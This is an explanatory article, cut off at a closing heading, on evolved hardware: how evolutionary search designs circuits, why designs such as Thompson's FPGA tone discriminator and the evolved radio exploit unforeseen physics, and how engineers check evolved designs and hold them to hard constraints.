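# Evolved hardware in the field: verifying and constraining designs found by automated search

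## What is evolved hardware, and where is it used?

Evolved hardware is a physical design, such as a circuit, an antenna or a machine, that a computer program found by varying candidates and keeping the ones that scored best. People specify only what the design should do and how to score the candidates. Research began in the early 1990s under the name "evolvable hardware". Most of it has concerned electronic circuits, although the first evolved objects to fly in space were antennas.

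Evolving hardware is attractive partly because it automates design and partly because it can produce new designs. In the survey *Evolutionary hardware design*, Sekanina calls an evolved circuit innovative when it beats existing designs of its kind on some measure, such as chip area, speed, precision, energy use or reliability. The search can find designs that engineers overlook out of habit. But the people who chose how to score candidate designs did not foresee the result, so they have to find reasons to trust it after it has appeared.

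### The search loop

Before a design can evolve, someone has to choose an encoding, a way of writing any candidate design as a string of symbols. Researchers call the string a chromosome and each symbol a gene. The genes might be lengths and bending angles for a wire antenna, while for a digital circuit they are the gate types and the connections between gates.

The search program, or optimiser, starts with a population of random strings or variations on a design that already works. An evaluator, which may be a simulator, a test rig or another program, builds each candidate from its string, feeds it chosen inputs and compares its responses with the desired ones. A rule called the fitness function turns that comparison into a score. The optimiser keeps the high-scoring candidates and makes new ones from them by mutation (changing a few genes) or crossover (splicing two strings together). The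 process repeats until a candidate achieves a perfect score or the allotted number of rounds runs out.

The scoring method depends on how much the designers know about the right answer. A multiplier has one correct output for each input, so the evaluator can try all the inputs and count the correct bits. An image filter has no complete list of correct outputs. Sekanina explains that the evaluator instead measures the filter's average error on a set of training images, and the designers then check the winner on images not used in the search.

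### A circuit as a list of integers

Julian Miller introduced Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) in 2000, and it remains a standard method for evolving digital circuits. The name comes from the grid on which it lays out gates, though many researchers now use a single row. *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* (2026) gives the usual encoding, in which three integers describe each gate, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its logic function. A few more integers at the end identify the gates that drive the circuit's outputs. A gate may take its inputs only from the circuit's inputs or from earlier gates, so no signal can loop back.

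Take a circuit with two inputs, numbered 0 and 1, and four gates, numbered 2 to 5. Let function code 1 stand for NAND, a gate whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. One candidate is this list:

`0,1,1   0,2,1   1,2,1   2,4,1   5`

Gate 2 combines the two inputs. Gate 3 combines input 0 with gate 2, gate 4 combines input 1 with gate 2, and gate 5 combines gates 2 and 4. The last integer selects gate 5 as the output. Nothing in the circuit uses gate 3, so it doesn't affect the output.

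Suppose the designers want an exclusive-or, whose output is 1 when the inputs differ. The candidate copies input 1, so its output is correct for two of the four input combinations. A mutation then changes the tenth integer from 2 to 3, so gate 5 takes its first input from gate 3 instead of gate 2. This brings the idle gate into use, and the circuit is now correct for all four combinations.

| Inputs 0 and 1 | Wanted output | Before the mutation | After the mutation |
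|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A common fitness function for small circuits, which Sekanina sets out, is

$$f = b \ \text{ if } b < n_o 2^{n_i}, \qquad f = b + (N - z) \ \text{ if } b = n_o 2^{n_i}$$

Here $b$ is the number of correct output bits over all possible inputs, $n_i$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, $N$ is the number of gates available and $z$ is the number in use. The mutation above raises the score from 2 to 4. On a grid with room for six gates, the same circuit would get two extra points for its unused gates, and any correct circuit with fewer gates would score higher. The bonus applies only when every output bit is correct, so using fewer gates can't compensate for a wrong output.

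CGP usually keeps one parent per round and compares it with a few mutated copies. If a copy ties with its parent, the copy replaces it. A change to gate 3 in the first list could therefore have survived, even though it would not have affected the output. *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design* (2020) calls such changes neutral mutations. Many researchers think they help a search escape dead ends, but the evidence is mixed. Vasicek (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, reports that they brought no advantage when he used CGP to shrink large existing circuits.

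### Simulated or physical, finished or still changing

In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores the candidates, and engineers build only the winner. In intrinsic evolution, the optimiser loads every candidate onto real hardware and measures how it behaves. The hardware is typically an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic changes when a new configuration is loaded. Anyone can reproduce extrinsic results in the simulator. A search on a physical chip can exploit effects that the usual design models leave out, and the finished circuit may then depend on them.

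The search can end before a circuit is deployed or continue while it is in use. Vasicek distinguishes evolutionary circuit design, which uses evolution to meet a fixed specification, from evolvable circuits, in which the evolutionary algorithm is part of the device and reconfigures it in service to adapt or repair it. *Going back to our roots*, a paper on computing with biological materials, describes the second practice as continuous evolution and gives its benefit as a quicker response to a changing environment. Continuous evolution also makes a circuit harder to check. Engineers can study a fixed design for as long as they like before manufacture, but a circuit that keeps evolving may soon differ from the version they studied.

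### What a language model changes

Random mutation wastes most of the search effort. When Vasicek optimised real circuits, the search went through about 180 candidates for each acceptable one, so invalid circuits took up roughly 99.5% of the running time. He called for "informed mutations" that would draw on knowledge of the problem, but left open how to get them.

Large language models can now propose the changes in an evolutionary search. The chief example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop. A programmer supplies instructions, a first piece of code and an evaluator. The system selects earlier programs from its database to include in a prompt, and the language model proposes changes. The system then compiles and scores the results and returns only the top-ranked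 correct programs to the database. It also deliberately maintains some variety so that one early success does not take over the population.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's mutations respect the syntax of the programming language and draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the user. Each mutation also costs far more than a random change, so the search often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than a search that uses random changes. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still reached a record result for less money. Some runs that used only top models did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

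A language model also changes the form of a hardware candidate, because it can work on RTL (register-transfer level), the code-like description from which software tools produce a chip's gates. RTL is written in languages that engineers already read, such as Verilog. *EvolVE* (2026) applies evolutionary search to Verilog in this way. *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* keeps the older CGP encoding and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for mutation.

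A language model may produce more sensible candidates than a random-number generator, but a high score still means only that a candidate did well on what the fitness function measured.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking whether a finished design meets its specification, the written statement of what the design must and must not do. For the exclusive-or circuit, checking the four rows of its truth table is enough to verify the logic. If the specification also limits delay or power consumption, the table doesn't show whether the circuit meets those limits, and the fitness function used to select the circuit didn't measure them either.

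Validation means checking whether the specification describes what is needed. If the surrounding machine needed an ordinary OR, whose output is also 1 when both inputs are 1, the exclusive-or circuit would pass verification but give the wrong answer in use. More evolution cannot fix this, because the mistake is in the specification.

Assurance is about the grounds other people, such as customers or regulators, have for believing the answers to both questions. Engineers often set out those grounds in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a conventional design, part of the evidence is the designer's explanation of why each component is there. A design produced by random mutation comes with no such explanation, and although a language model can write one, it also needs checking.

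### What has reached service

Few evolved designs are documented as being used in working equipment. NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried evolved antennas, according to the NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Tech Briefs described these antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. NASA's lunar probe LADEE later carried three more evolved antennas.

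The main case in digital electronics is recent. Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip, would include an arithmetic circuit rewritten by AlphaEvolve, and in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) it describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. These are a company's statements about its own product, and they give neither the chip generation nor the size of the savings.

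Most other results are laboratory demonstrations, though some are good. Sekanina reports that an evolved filter for speckled images improved filtering quality by an average of 5 decibels over 25 test images and used 25% less of an FPGA than the standard median filter. Researchers have also evolved approximate circuits, which give up some accuracy to save area or power. *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators* (2020) uses collections of these circuits to design chips that run neural networks. Vasicek thinks hardware engineers have been most receptive to evolved designs for approximate circuits, since conventional tools are not built to produce them.

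Elsewhere, engineers have been sceptical, and researchers in the field have explained why. According to Vasicek, the most complex digital circuit evolved directly from gates in the first two decades had tens of gates and around 20 inputs. In industry, a complex circuit would have a hundred inputs and thousands of gates. Going from a 4-bit to a 5-bit multiplier roughly doubles the number of gates, but it took more than 170 times as many evaluations. Engineers also disliked that the method gives different results on different runs, and that for years researchers judged circuits by gate count while engineers worried about delay and power. Vasicek himself complains that researchers would evolve a circuit without asking whether anybody needed it.

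Results improved once researchers stopped always starting from scratch. Vasicek started with working circuits and used faster methods to check each change, cutting the gate count by 34% on average across 100 real benchmark circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates. When he and Sekanina evolved circuits from scratch, gate by gate, the most complex one had around 155 gates. AlphaEvolve likewise changed a TPU circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, so they had a working original to compare it with.

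## Why do evolved designs behave in ways their designers did not foresee?

An optimiser keeps designs that score well, and the score depends on everything that affects the measurement. On a physical chip, that includes room temperature, stray electrical coupling between neighbouring wires and quirks of the test equipment. In a simulator, it includes programming errors and rounding. The optimiser keeps a mutation that raises the score through one of these, just as it keeps one that improves the design in a way an engineer would recognise.

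Engineers rarely produce such designs themselves, because they work from simplified models. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how they usually break a system into parts that people can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and do the same at each higher level. A digital designer, for example, treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, and must then ensure that its behavior between those states never affects the result. Without such restrictions, the designer would have to consider the differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit at once. Intrinsic evolution needs neither the equations nor the restrictions, so the designers' models are little help in predicting what it will find.

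Reading an optimiser's code doesn't help much in predicting what it will produce. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, point out that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. They asked researchers for first-hand stories of evolution defying expectations, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The stories come from many groups working on very different problems, but they can't show how often surprises happen because the organisers asked only for surprises.

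### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, carried out what he describes as the first intrinsic evolution of an FPGA configuration. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish between 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Distinguishing the two tones is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor, because the circuit can time the input against them. Thompson supplied neither. Each cell of the chip responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals about five orders of magnitude longer than the delay of its parts. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

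Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, a Xilinx XC6216 with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, exchange signals with its four neighbours and pass a signal straight across itself. Designs could contain feedback loops. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each candidate design. The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

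To score a candidate, the equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, the score was proportional to

$$\left| k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \right|$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. A candidate scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones, and the absolute value means that either tone may produce the higher voltage.

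With the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ both set to 1, a circuit that merely passed its input to its output scored above zero because of small frequency effects in the measurement, and the search got stuck there. Thompson adjusted the constants until such a circuit scored zero. Earlier experiments had failed because the scoring rule measured only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, so the search had no series of small improvements to follow.

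None of the first 50 circuits responded to the tones. The best one held its output at 5 volts throughout and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, because the cells were not working as logic gates. A logic gate is a high-gain amplifier made of a few transistors. Digital designers keep its output at one extreme or the other so that they can read it as 0 or 1, but the score did not require this.

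At generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent measuring circuits at five seconds each.

To find out which cells mattered, he then traced every path that could lead to the output, which let him discard about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still performed as well. Some cells had too little influence for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for rare spikes. In the end, he could not fix the outputs of the remaining 32 cells without harming performance.

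Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them at a constant value severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect the others through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later attempts to explain the circuit got further but did not identify the physical effect behind its timing.

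The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C. At 31.2 °C, the circuit held its output at 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, a comfortable margin for both the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts at 43.0 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C. The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more.

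Finally, he loaded the last generation into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and the search recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best member's score also fell, though another member worked perfectly. The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type.

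### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit did what he asked, at least in the conditions he used. In another experiment connected to Sussex, some circuits scored well without doing the job. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal by itself. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the circuit had to reach it without capacitors, which conventional oscillators use for timing but which take up too much room on a chip. The experiment used ten transistors plugged into a board Layzell had built, with programmable switches that could connect the components in any combination.

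A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, the search had nothing to start from. He therefore gave credit for the strength of any output signal, even noise. The fitness function was

$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) \ \text{ if } f > 60\text{ Hz}, \qquad F = a \ \text{ otherwise}$$

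Here $a$ is the average amplitude and $f$ the average frequency over 20 samples, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. The experimenters foresaw interference from the 50 Hz mains, so they set the 60 Hz limit to stop a circuit from earning credit for picking up mains hum.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Scoring used 20 samples covering 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

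A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. Neither was among the ten components that the experimenters had supplied for the search. In some of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby and stayed high until the person left or touched an electrical earth.

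Several circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings in other ways. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory filtered its mains supply. Reloading such a circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the experimenters set the switches in the original order. In Layzell's earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to 0 volts, and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how the oscillators worked, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected failed to oscillate.

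### Flaws in simulated physics

Extrinsic evolution tests designs in a simulator, so stray radio waves and soldering irons can't affect them, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the real world. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with simulated muscles and control circuits, for tasks such as swimming and walking. In some runs the creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. No real body can propel itself this way, but the simulator allowed it because of a bug in how it handled momentum. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims links to a reel of outtakes and describes the creatures' tricks as "unexpected methods of cheating".

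A simulator can also go wrong without an obvious bug. Lehman and colleagues tell how Sims's swimmers benefited from errors in the Euler method, which advances a simulation in short steps and treats the rates of change as constant within each step. A weight on a spring shows how this creates energy. Let the weight have position $x$, velocity $v$ and angular frequency $\omega$, and let each step last $h$. One Euler step gives

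$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The energy of the weight is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$ and ought to stay constant. After the step it is instead proportional to

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

So the energy grows at every step, and grows more when the motion is faster. If $h\omega = 0.1$, the energy rises by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. At a tenth of that frequency, it rises by only about 1% over 100 steps. A programmer who tried the simulator on slow movements would probably see nothing wrong. But a search that rewards speed will favour bodies that vibrate fast enough to pick up the extra energy.

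Sims later used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the length of each step. He also warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any remaining bugs that leaked energy, and would even find rounding errors.

A circuit simulator that works well for engineers may still give misleading scores in an evolutionary search. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, explains that commercial programs such as SPICE are tools for conventional design, so they model transistors most accurately in the arrangements engineers normally use. Evolved circuits often use transistors in other ways, where the model and the real device may differ considerably. Layzell thought that such a circuit was unlikely to work once built.

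### Three kinds of surprise

These experiments produced different kinds of surprises, which need different checks. Let $F(d,c)$ be the score of design $d$ under conditions $c$, and let $W(d,c)$ measure how well the design does the job people want. The evaluator scores candidates under conditions $c_0$, so the search uses only $F(d,c_0)$, but the designers want $W(d,c)$ to be high under all conditions $c$ in which the product has to work.

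| Surprise | What is true of the design | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen means to the intended end | $W(d,c)$ is high wherever it needs to be, but through a mechanism nobody planned | Inspect the structure, or disable parts one at a time |
| Success only under the evaluation conditions | $W(d,c_0)$ is high, but $W(d,c)$ is low in other conditions the design must face | Repeat the tests in other conditions and on other copies of the hardware |
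| High score without the intended function | $F(d,c_0)$ is high, but $W(d,c_0)$ is low | Measure the intended behaviour directly, with equipment the search did not use |

A design that works in an unforeseen way isn't necessarily faulty. Layzell describes a crossover filter, which sends high frequencies to one loudspeaker and low frequencies to another, that John Koza's group evolved in simulation. Engineers simplify the job by designing two independent filters, but Koza's circuit had numerous connections between the two halves. If a filter like this meets its specification under all the conditions in which it must work, its odd wiring is no reason to reject it. Testing its behaviour won't reveal anything unusual, so engineers who want to know about the wiring have to inspect the circuit itself.

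Looking for the mechanism is still worthwhile, because a strange one makes the other tests harder to plan. Engineers normally choose test conditions by considering what a circuit depends on, and nobody would have thought to test the effect of unplugging a soldering iron on the next bench. Thompson's experiment with disabled cells didn't explain the circuit, but it showed that cells without a connection to the output mattered, a sign that the wiring diagram leaves something out.

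Thompson's light bulb, open windows and move to another part of the chip are examples of the second check in the table. Sims's paddling creatures also belong in that row. They did travel in the simulated world, but its physics was faulty. Running the same creature in a different simulator, or in the same one with shorter steps, would probably have exposed such errors without anyone building the creature. Building a circuit that evolved in simulation tests it in the same way.

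The evolved radios would have failed even in the laboratory where they evolved if the fitness function had measured the right thing. An oscilloscope exposed them by showing the signal itself rather than the score. Watching for longer than 2 milliseconds would also have helped, since the signals seemed stable only over short periods. Repeating the original evaluation while the computers were running might just have given the same high score. Evaluators made entirely of software can fail in the same way, which matters when a search works on RTL code.

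An evolved circuit can also depend on the equipment used to test it. One of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, so an engineer who tested it with the oscilloscope connected would have wrongly concluded that it worked on its own. Engineers therefore have to run at least one test with all laboratory equipment removed, except for whatever the finished product will have around it.

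### The case for leaving evolution unconstrained

Thompson argued from the start against avoiding these problems by forbidding feedback loops and requiring a clock. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) point out that the usual rules of digital design exist to keep the designer's model accurate. A clock, for example, gives transistors time to settle before anything uses their output, so the designer can ignore how they behave while switching. But it also rules out every circuit that would use the switching behaviour. Intrinsic evolution doesn't rely on the model, so it doesn't need these rules, and some of the circuits they exclude may be better.

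An experiment with a robot supported this. The robot had to stay away from the walls of a small arena, and its only information came from two sonars, pointing left and right. A conventional controller would time the echoes, calculate a speed for each wheel and convert those speeds into pulses for the motors. In the evolved controller, the sonar signals went straight into a small circuit that drove the motors directly. The search could set the clock's speed and decide, for each signal, whether it had to wait for the clock. After 35 generations, the robot avoided walls well. One such controller used only 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops (one-bit storage elements), not counting the parts that generated the clock signal.

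The controller evolved on real hardware, but the robot's wheels spun in the air while a computer simulated the room and supplied realistic, noisy sonar echoes. The behaviour transferred well to a real room.

Thompson and colleagues also ran the search under the usual constraint that every signal must follow the clock, and all three runs failed to produce a working controller. Three more runs, in which no signal could follow the clock, produced recognisable wall-avoiders that were much worse than the original. This is fairly direct evidence that a standard design rule can exclude useful circuits, although six runs on one small task are too few to show how often it does so. It also suggests that the original controller was better because the search could choose where to use the clock, since removing the clock made the results worse.

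The tone discriminator is weaker evidence. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his 32 cells took up significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but he had no rival design for comparison and admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. He also argued for freedom on practical grounds, since a search is more likely to find a solution if it can solve the problem in more ways. For example, his fitness function allowed the output to be high for either tone, and during the run the best circuit's output switched from high for the 1 kHz tone to low without any loss of score.

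### The price in portability

A circuit that depends on the fine details of one chip may not work on the next, because no two chips are exactly alike. Before the FPGA experiment, Thompson and colleagues had seen an extreme case in simulation. They gave 100 logic gates fixed random delays of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds and evolved a network to oscillate at 1 kHz. By generation 40 the best network had reached about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower than the best one in the first generation. It combined fast signals of slightly different frequencies to produce a much slower beat. When they gave the same network a new set of random delays, it performed no better than a random circuit.

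The tone discriminator lost only about 7% of its score when it was moved, so real circuits do not necessarily fail that completely. But the score is an average over the test bursts, and a small drop can still mean wrong outputs in service. Evolving the circuit a little further on each chip would solve the problem for that chip. At 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per circuit, Thompson's 100 generations of recovery amount to about seven hours of testing. Each unit would then have a slightly different circuit, so checks made on one would not automatically apply to the others.

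The other option is to score every candidate on several chips and at several temperatures during the search, so that only circuits that tolerate these differences score well. This removes some of the freedom that made the unconstrained approach attractive, because a circuit can no longer benefit from a quirk of one chip. Thompson and colleagues thought plenty would be left to exploit, since many physical effects that conventional designers ignore are the same on every chip of a given type.

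## Which rules must a design satisfy whatever its score, and where should they be enforced?

Scoring each candidate on several chips makes a fragile design less likely to win but doesn't rule it out, because a design that fails on one chip can still have the best average if it does very well on the others. Some requirements should not be traded off in this way. For example, a motor controller that exceeds its speed limit is unacceptable, however small it is.

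A constitutional constraint is a rule that people fix before the search starts and that no gain in score can outweigh. The term is not established in hardware engineering, but engineers have other names for the idea. In optimisation, a hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. In formal verification, a safety property is a statement that a bad event never happens, and an invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach. Chip manufacturers set design rules, such as a minimum distance between neighbouring wires, and reject layouts that break them.

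Unlike these names, the word "constitutional" also means that the search may not change the rule. AI researchers sometimes use the word in nearly the opposite sense. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a search starts with a blank constitution for a simulated society and may freely write, modify or remove rules to raise a score.

### Why a penalty is not a rule

The easiest way to discourage designs that break a rule is to make their scores worse. Suppose a circuit's score is its area plus a penalty for breaking any rule, and lower is better. One design obeys every rule and has an area of 100, while another breaks a rule and has an area of 60. A penalty of 30 gives the second design a score of 90, so it still beats the first, but a penalty of 50 raises its score to 110, and it loses.

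The order changes at a penalty of 40. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call this the critical penalty coefficient. If the lawful design costs $f_1$, and the unlawful one costs $f_2$ and breaks the rule by an amount $\varphi$, the critical value is

$$R^* = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\varphi}$$

How large a penalty must be to keep a rule-breaking design from winning depends on the designs being compared, which are unknown when the search begins. For example, if the score is area plus penalties and lower is better, a circuit that breaks a rule and has an area of 45 scores 95 after a penalty of 50. It then ranks ahead of a circuit that follows every rule but has an area above 95.

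A very large penalty solves this only in some cases. If every area lies between 0 and 1,000, a flat penalty of more than 1,000 ranks every design that breaks a rule behind every design that breaks none. But penalties usually grow with the size of the violation, so that the search can favour designs that are closer to meeting the rules. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) describes a common form, in which the optimiser squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight. With a weight of 1,000, a design that exceeds a limit by 10% gets a penalty of only 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, so the circuit with an area of 60 would score 70 and win again.

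Large weights can also damage the search. Deb used a genetic algorithm to minimize the cost of a welded beam, with limits on stress, buckling and deflection. With a weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs found no beam that met the limits in about 40,000 evaluations. With larger weights, all 50 runs found one, but most ended with a cost more than 50% above the best possible. The first beam to meet the limits had such an advantage that its descendants took over the population before the search found any alternatives.

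In outright rejection, which researchers call the death penalty, the optimiser discards any candidate that breaks a rule and generates another until one passes. This method needs no penalty weight. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) describes it as the simplest method but a slow one, with a high risk that the search will stagnate. The search also gets no information about whether a rejected candidate came close to passing.

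Deb's method always ranks a design that satisfies every rule above one that breaks any. It compares two designs that satisfy every rule by score alone, and two that break rules only by how badly they break them, so the search can make progress before it finds a design that satisfies them all. Because the method never adds the score to the size of the violations, it needs no weight to trade one against the other.

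This ranking may still be too strict for some searches. Runarsson and Yao point out that designs that satisfy the rules can lie in separate regions with only rule-breaking designs between them, so a search that avoids rule-breaking designs may never cross from one region to another. When at least one of two candidates breaks a rule, their method compares the two by score alone with a fixed probability, 45% in the main tests, and otherwise compares them by their violations. They report better results than the latest published ones on all but one of 13 test problems.

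A rule for the finished design need not apply to all its ancestors. The optimiser may keep a candidate that breaks the rule and evolve further designs from it, provided that it can never return such a candidate as the result. If the search ends without a design that satisfies every rule, the optimiser must report failure instead of returning the least bad candidate.

### From a sentence to a check

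Most rules start as ordinary sentences. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), engineers gather requirements from text, tables and timing diagrams, identify the signals involved, and write the requirements as assertions, which are statements about signals that a tool can check. This is harder when a sentence is ambiguous or incomplete, and even short rules leave a lot for the engineer to decide.

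| Rule in plain language | Model and checkable statement | Assumptions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output never exceeds a limit | Equations of the system: the output is at or below the limit at every step, from every permitted start | The equations match the device; starts, disturbances and actuator strength stay within stated ranges | Proof that the system can't leave a safe set of states |
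| Two signals are never active together | RTL: the signals are never both 1 at a clock edge | Inputs are legal and the circuit starts from a proper reset | Proof over all reachable states, or simulation of chosen cases |
| No path joins two isolated regions | Graph of connections: no route leads from one region to the other | Every coupling that matters appears in the graph | Graph search, then comparison of the layout with the circuit diagram |
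| Emissions stay within a band | Spectrum of a working unit: power outside the band is below a stated maximum at each frequency | The unit, its cables and its operating mode are typical of the product | Measurement in a shielded room |

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, show how to prove that a design stays within a limit. Their search designs controllers for a spacecraft docking with another. The craft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. With relative position $r$, relative velocity $v$ and constants $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, the limit is

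$$\|v\|^2 \le \nu_0^2 + \nu_1^2\|r\|^2$$

Each candidate consists of a controller and a certificate, which is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state $z$ (the craft's position and velocity). The checker looks for a value $c$ such that every planned starting state has $V(z) \le c$ and every state with $V(z) \le c$ obeys the speed limit. It also checks that each control step makes $V$ smaller. If both checks pass, the craft starts inside the region $V(z) \le c$ and can never leave it, so it never breaks the limit.

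Simulation gives weaker evidence than a certificate because it covers only the approaches that are run, while a certificate has to cover every state in the region at every later step. One standard controller broke no speed limit in the simulated approaches, yet Jain and colleagues found no certificate for it. They stress that the lack of a certificate doesn't make the controller unsafe.

The proof also holds only for its model. It covers the moments when the controller acts, not the motion in between, and it relies on the Euler method, the approximation whose errors helped Sims's virtual swimmers. The main experiments assumed unlimited thrust. When Jain and colleagues limited it to 0.2 m/s², they could still certify 11 of the 12 docking designs they re-examined, but found no certificate for the other.

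For the rule about two signals, suppose that two units share a set of wires and must never drive them at the same time. If `grant_a` and `grant_b` give the units permission, the rule in SystemVerilog, the most common language for assertions, is

`assert property (@(posedge clk) !(grant_a && grant_b));`

*STELLAR* (2026) explains that a tool can prove such an assertion or check for violations during simulation. Neither method would detect an overlap that begins and ends between two clock edges. A circuit that never grants permission to either unit would also pass, so the specification needs another rule requiring the circuit to answer every request.

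Language models can draft assertions, but people have to review them. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) let a model revise its assertions over up to three rounds of feedback from a proof tool. On their benchmark, the method reached 93.7% syntactic correctness and 82.0% functional correctness, so a substantial number of assertions had valid syntax but were still wrong. These errors are more dangerous than bad syntax because a design can pass a check that tests the wrong rule.

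A program can check that two regions are isolated by following all the connections outward from every point in one of them. This check is exact for the wiring diagram, but it can't show that the regions have no influence on each other. Thompson's tone discriminator, for example, depended on cells with no connected path to its output. Engineers can add shared power lines to the graph and require a minimum distance between the regions, but they still have to measure whatever coupling remains.

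"Emissions stay within a band" could mean that the frequencies stay within an allotted range or that the strength stays between two levels. If it means frequency, the rule also needs a numerical limit on emissions outside the range, since every real transmitter produces some. A simulator can estimate emissions during the search, but the evolved radios used the tracks of their circuit board as an aerial, which a simulator would miss unless somebody had modelled the board. The deciding check is therefore a measurement on a built unit.

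### In the encoding, during the search or at the end

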